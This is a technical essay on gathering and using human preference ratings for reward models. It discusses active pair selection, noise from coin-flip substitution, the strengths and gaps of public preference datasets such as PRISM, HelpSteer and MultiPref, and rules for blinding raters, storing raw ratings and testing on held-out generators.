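Jayasinghe's group proves that the estimated ranking converges on the true one if every pair keeps getting a share of the comparisons. The two best rules don't guarantee this. In one setting with 15 items, they tried only 49% and 66% of the possible pairs. Choosing a fifth of the comparisons at random as a safeguard raised these figures to 72% and 81%. This didn't make the rankings more accurate, but it barely reduced their accuracy.

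Another of their findings needs more caution. With ten items and 100 comparisons at moderate noise, they replaced 30% of the results with coin flips, and the typical ranking still had only about two of its 45 pairs in the wrong order. They suggest that this could save on human judgments, but leaving those comparisons out would save the same money without adding noise. Coin flips also distort the gaps between scores. A 90% preference becomes 78%, which cuts the gap on the Bradley–Terry scale by more than 40%. This would matter for rewards even if the order stayed the same.

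Active selection also makes the data less suitable for estimating $B$, because the chosen responses aren't typical. To avoid this, a developer can choose some responses at random and use only those to estimate the variances and the generators' averages.

### What public datasets record

A dataset for a prior over generators should ideally identify the generator and the rater and include repeated ratings. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, which has many raters for some prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, in which two experts and two crowdworkers judge each pair.

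| Dataset | Responses | Raters | Judgments of the same response or pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Up to four of 21 models per opening prompt | 1,500, identified | 1 |
| Community Alignment | Four per turn, all from one model | 3,603, identified | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| HelpSteer2 | Two per prompt, from different sources | About 1,000, not identified | 3 to 5 collected, at most 3 kept |
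| HelpSteer3 | Two per prompt, from two of 17 models | Over 6,400; labels average three of them | 3 to 5 collected, 3 kept |
| MultiPref | Two per comparison | 227, identified | 4 |

PRISM is good for comparing generators and for learning how each person uses the scale, but it can't be used to estimate the noise variance. Several participants asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, but each saw newly written answers, so these aren't repeated ratings of the same answer.

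Community Alignment, by contrast, can show how much people disagree about the same responses, but it contains no differences between generators. Its responses are also unusually varied, because the prompt asked the model for answers that represent diverse values. Zhang and colleagues introduced this method because ordinary sampling rarely produced some kinds of answer. Only 15% of ordinary sets of four included a response expressing traditional values, compared with 60% of the sets produced with the new prompt. This variety helps a reward model learn what different people want, but an estimate of $T$ from such data would be too high for ordinary responses, and an estimate of $B$ would be too low.

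HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 both include several generators and repeated ratings, but filtering has removed much of the disagreement between raters. In HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.465 in the first batches to 0.791 in the final data. Clearer instructions explain part of this increase, but the developers also discarded about half of the ratings. If kappa is treated as a correlation, the weight on the overall average is 0.535 for the early ratings and 0.209 for the final ones. For new ratings as noisy as the early ones, the lower weight would produce a mean squared error about 43% larger than the higher weight would.

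MultiPref has four judgments per pair, which makes it a promising source for estimating the noise variance. A developer can also use those judgments to check whether experts are more consistent than crowdworkers. To use MultiPref or the HelpSteer datasets for a prior over generators, a developer needs each response labeled with the model that wrote it, not just a list of the models involved.

Combining datasets is difficult because their scales differ. A noise variance estimated from MultiPref's choices doesn't apply to PRISM's 100-point slider. Someone who wants to shrink PRISM's scores would do better to estimate the variance by having new raters score a few hundred of its responses on the same slider.

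### Rules for collecting and testing

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote a response. If they take half a point off whenever they see B's name, neither shrinkage nor more ratings would correct the bias, because all of B's ratings share it. Hiding names removes the most obvious clue, though raters may still recognise a model's style. The stored data must still include the names, because the prior depends on them.

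Every newcomer should get a minimum number of ratings, regardless of its early estimates or its developer's record. In the running example, a minimum of 36 makes it very unlikely that the developer drops model C, and ten newcomers need only 360 ratings in total. The ratings should cover a random sample of the prompts that incumbents also answer. A newcomer that excels only at medicine may need a separate minimum for each type of task.

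Developers should store the raw ratings next to the shrunken estimates, along with the rater, the prompt, the order in which the responses appeared, and the average and weight used to compute each estimate. Suppose the database keeps only the estimates, and a later program treats them as ratings. If C's ratings average 8 and the developer shrinks each one toward 6, giving the 6 a weight of 0.6, the stored values average 6.8. C's recorded average then stays near 6.8 however many responses it writes. With the raw ratings, the developer can correct the average and recompute every estimate.

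Raw data should include the ratings that a filter removes. The HelpSteer2-Preference data of Wang and colleagues, for example, use only the three most similar preferences, so a set of −3, 1, 2 and 3 would lose the −3. A reward model may learn more easily from the filtered labels, but the missing rating is part of the noise that $B$ has to account for.

Finally, tests should include generators that are absent from the training data. A random split puts the same generators in both the training and test sets, so a reward model can score higher by memorising which ones usually win. With 17 generators and two per prompt, holding out three and removing every pair that involves them leaves about 67% of the pairs for training.

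The held-out generators should resemble the new models the developer expects. HelpSteer3 includes four Gemma models, so holding out only one of them is a poor test for a model from a new company. Holding out a whole family is better, and so is training on older models and testing on later ones. Testing on later models can also show whether the prior's starting values are too low for new models in general.

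The test responses need repeated ratings so that a developer can distinguish the reward model's errors from the raters'. The developer can then compare how often truly good responses from new and established generators pass the same mark. In the running example, with one rating per response and a pass mark of 7, 67% of A's good responses pass, compared with 45% of C's.
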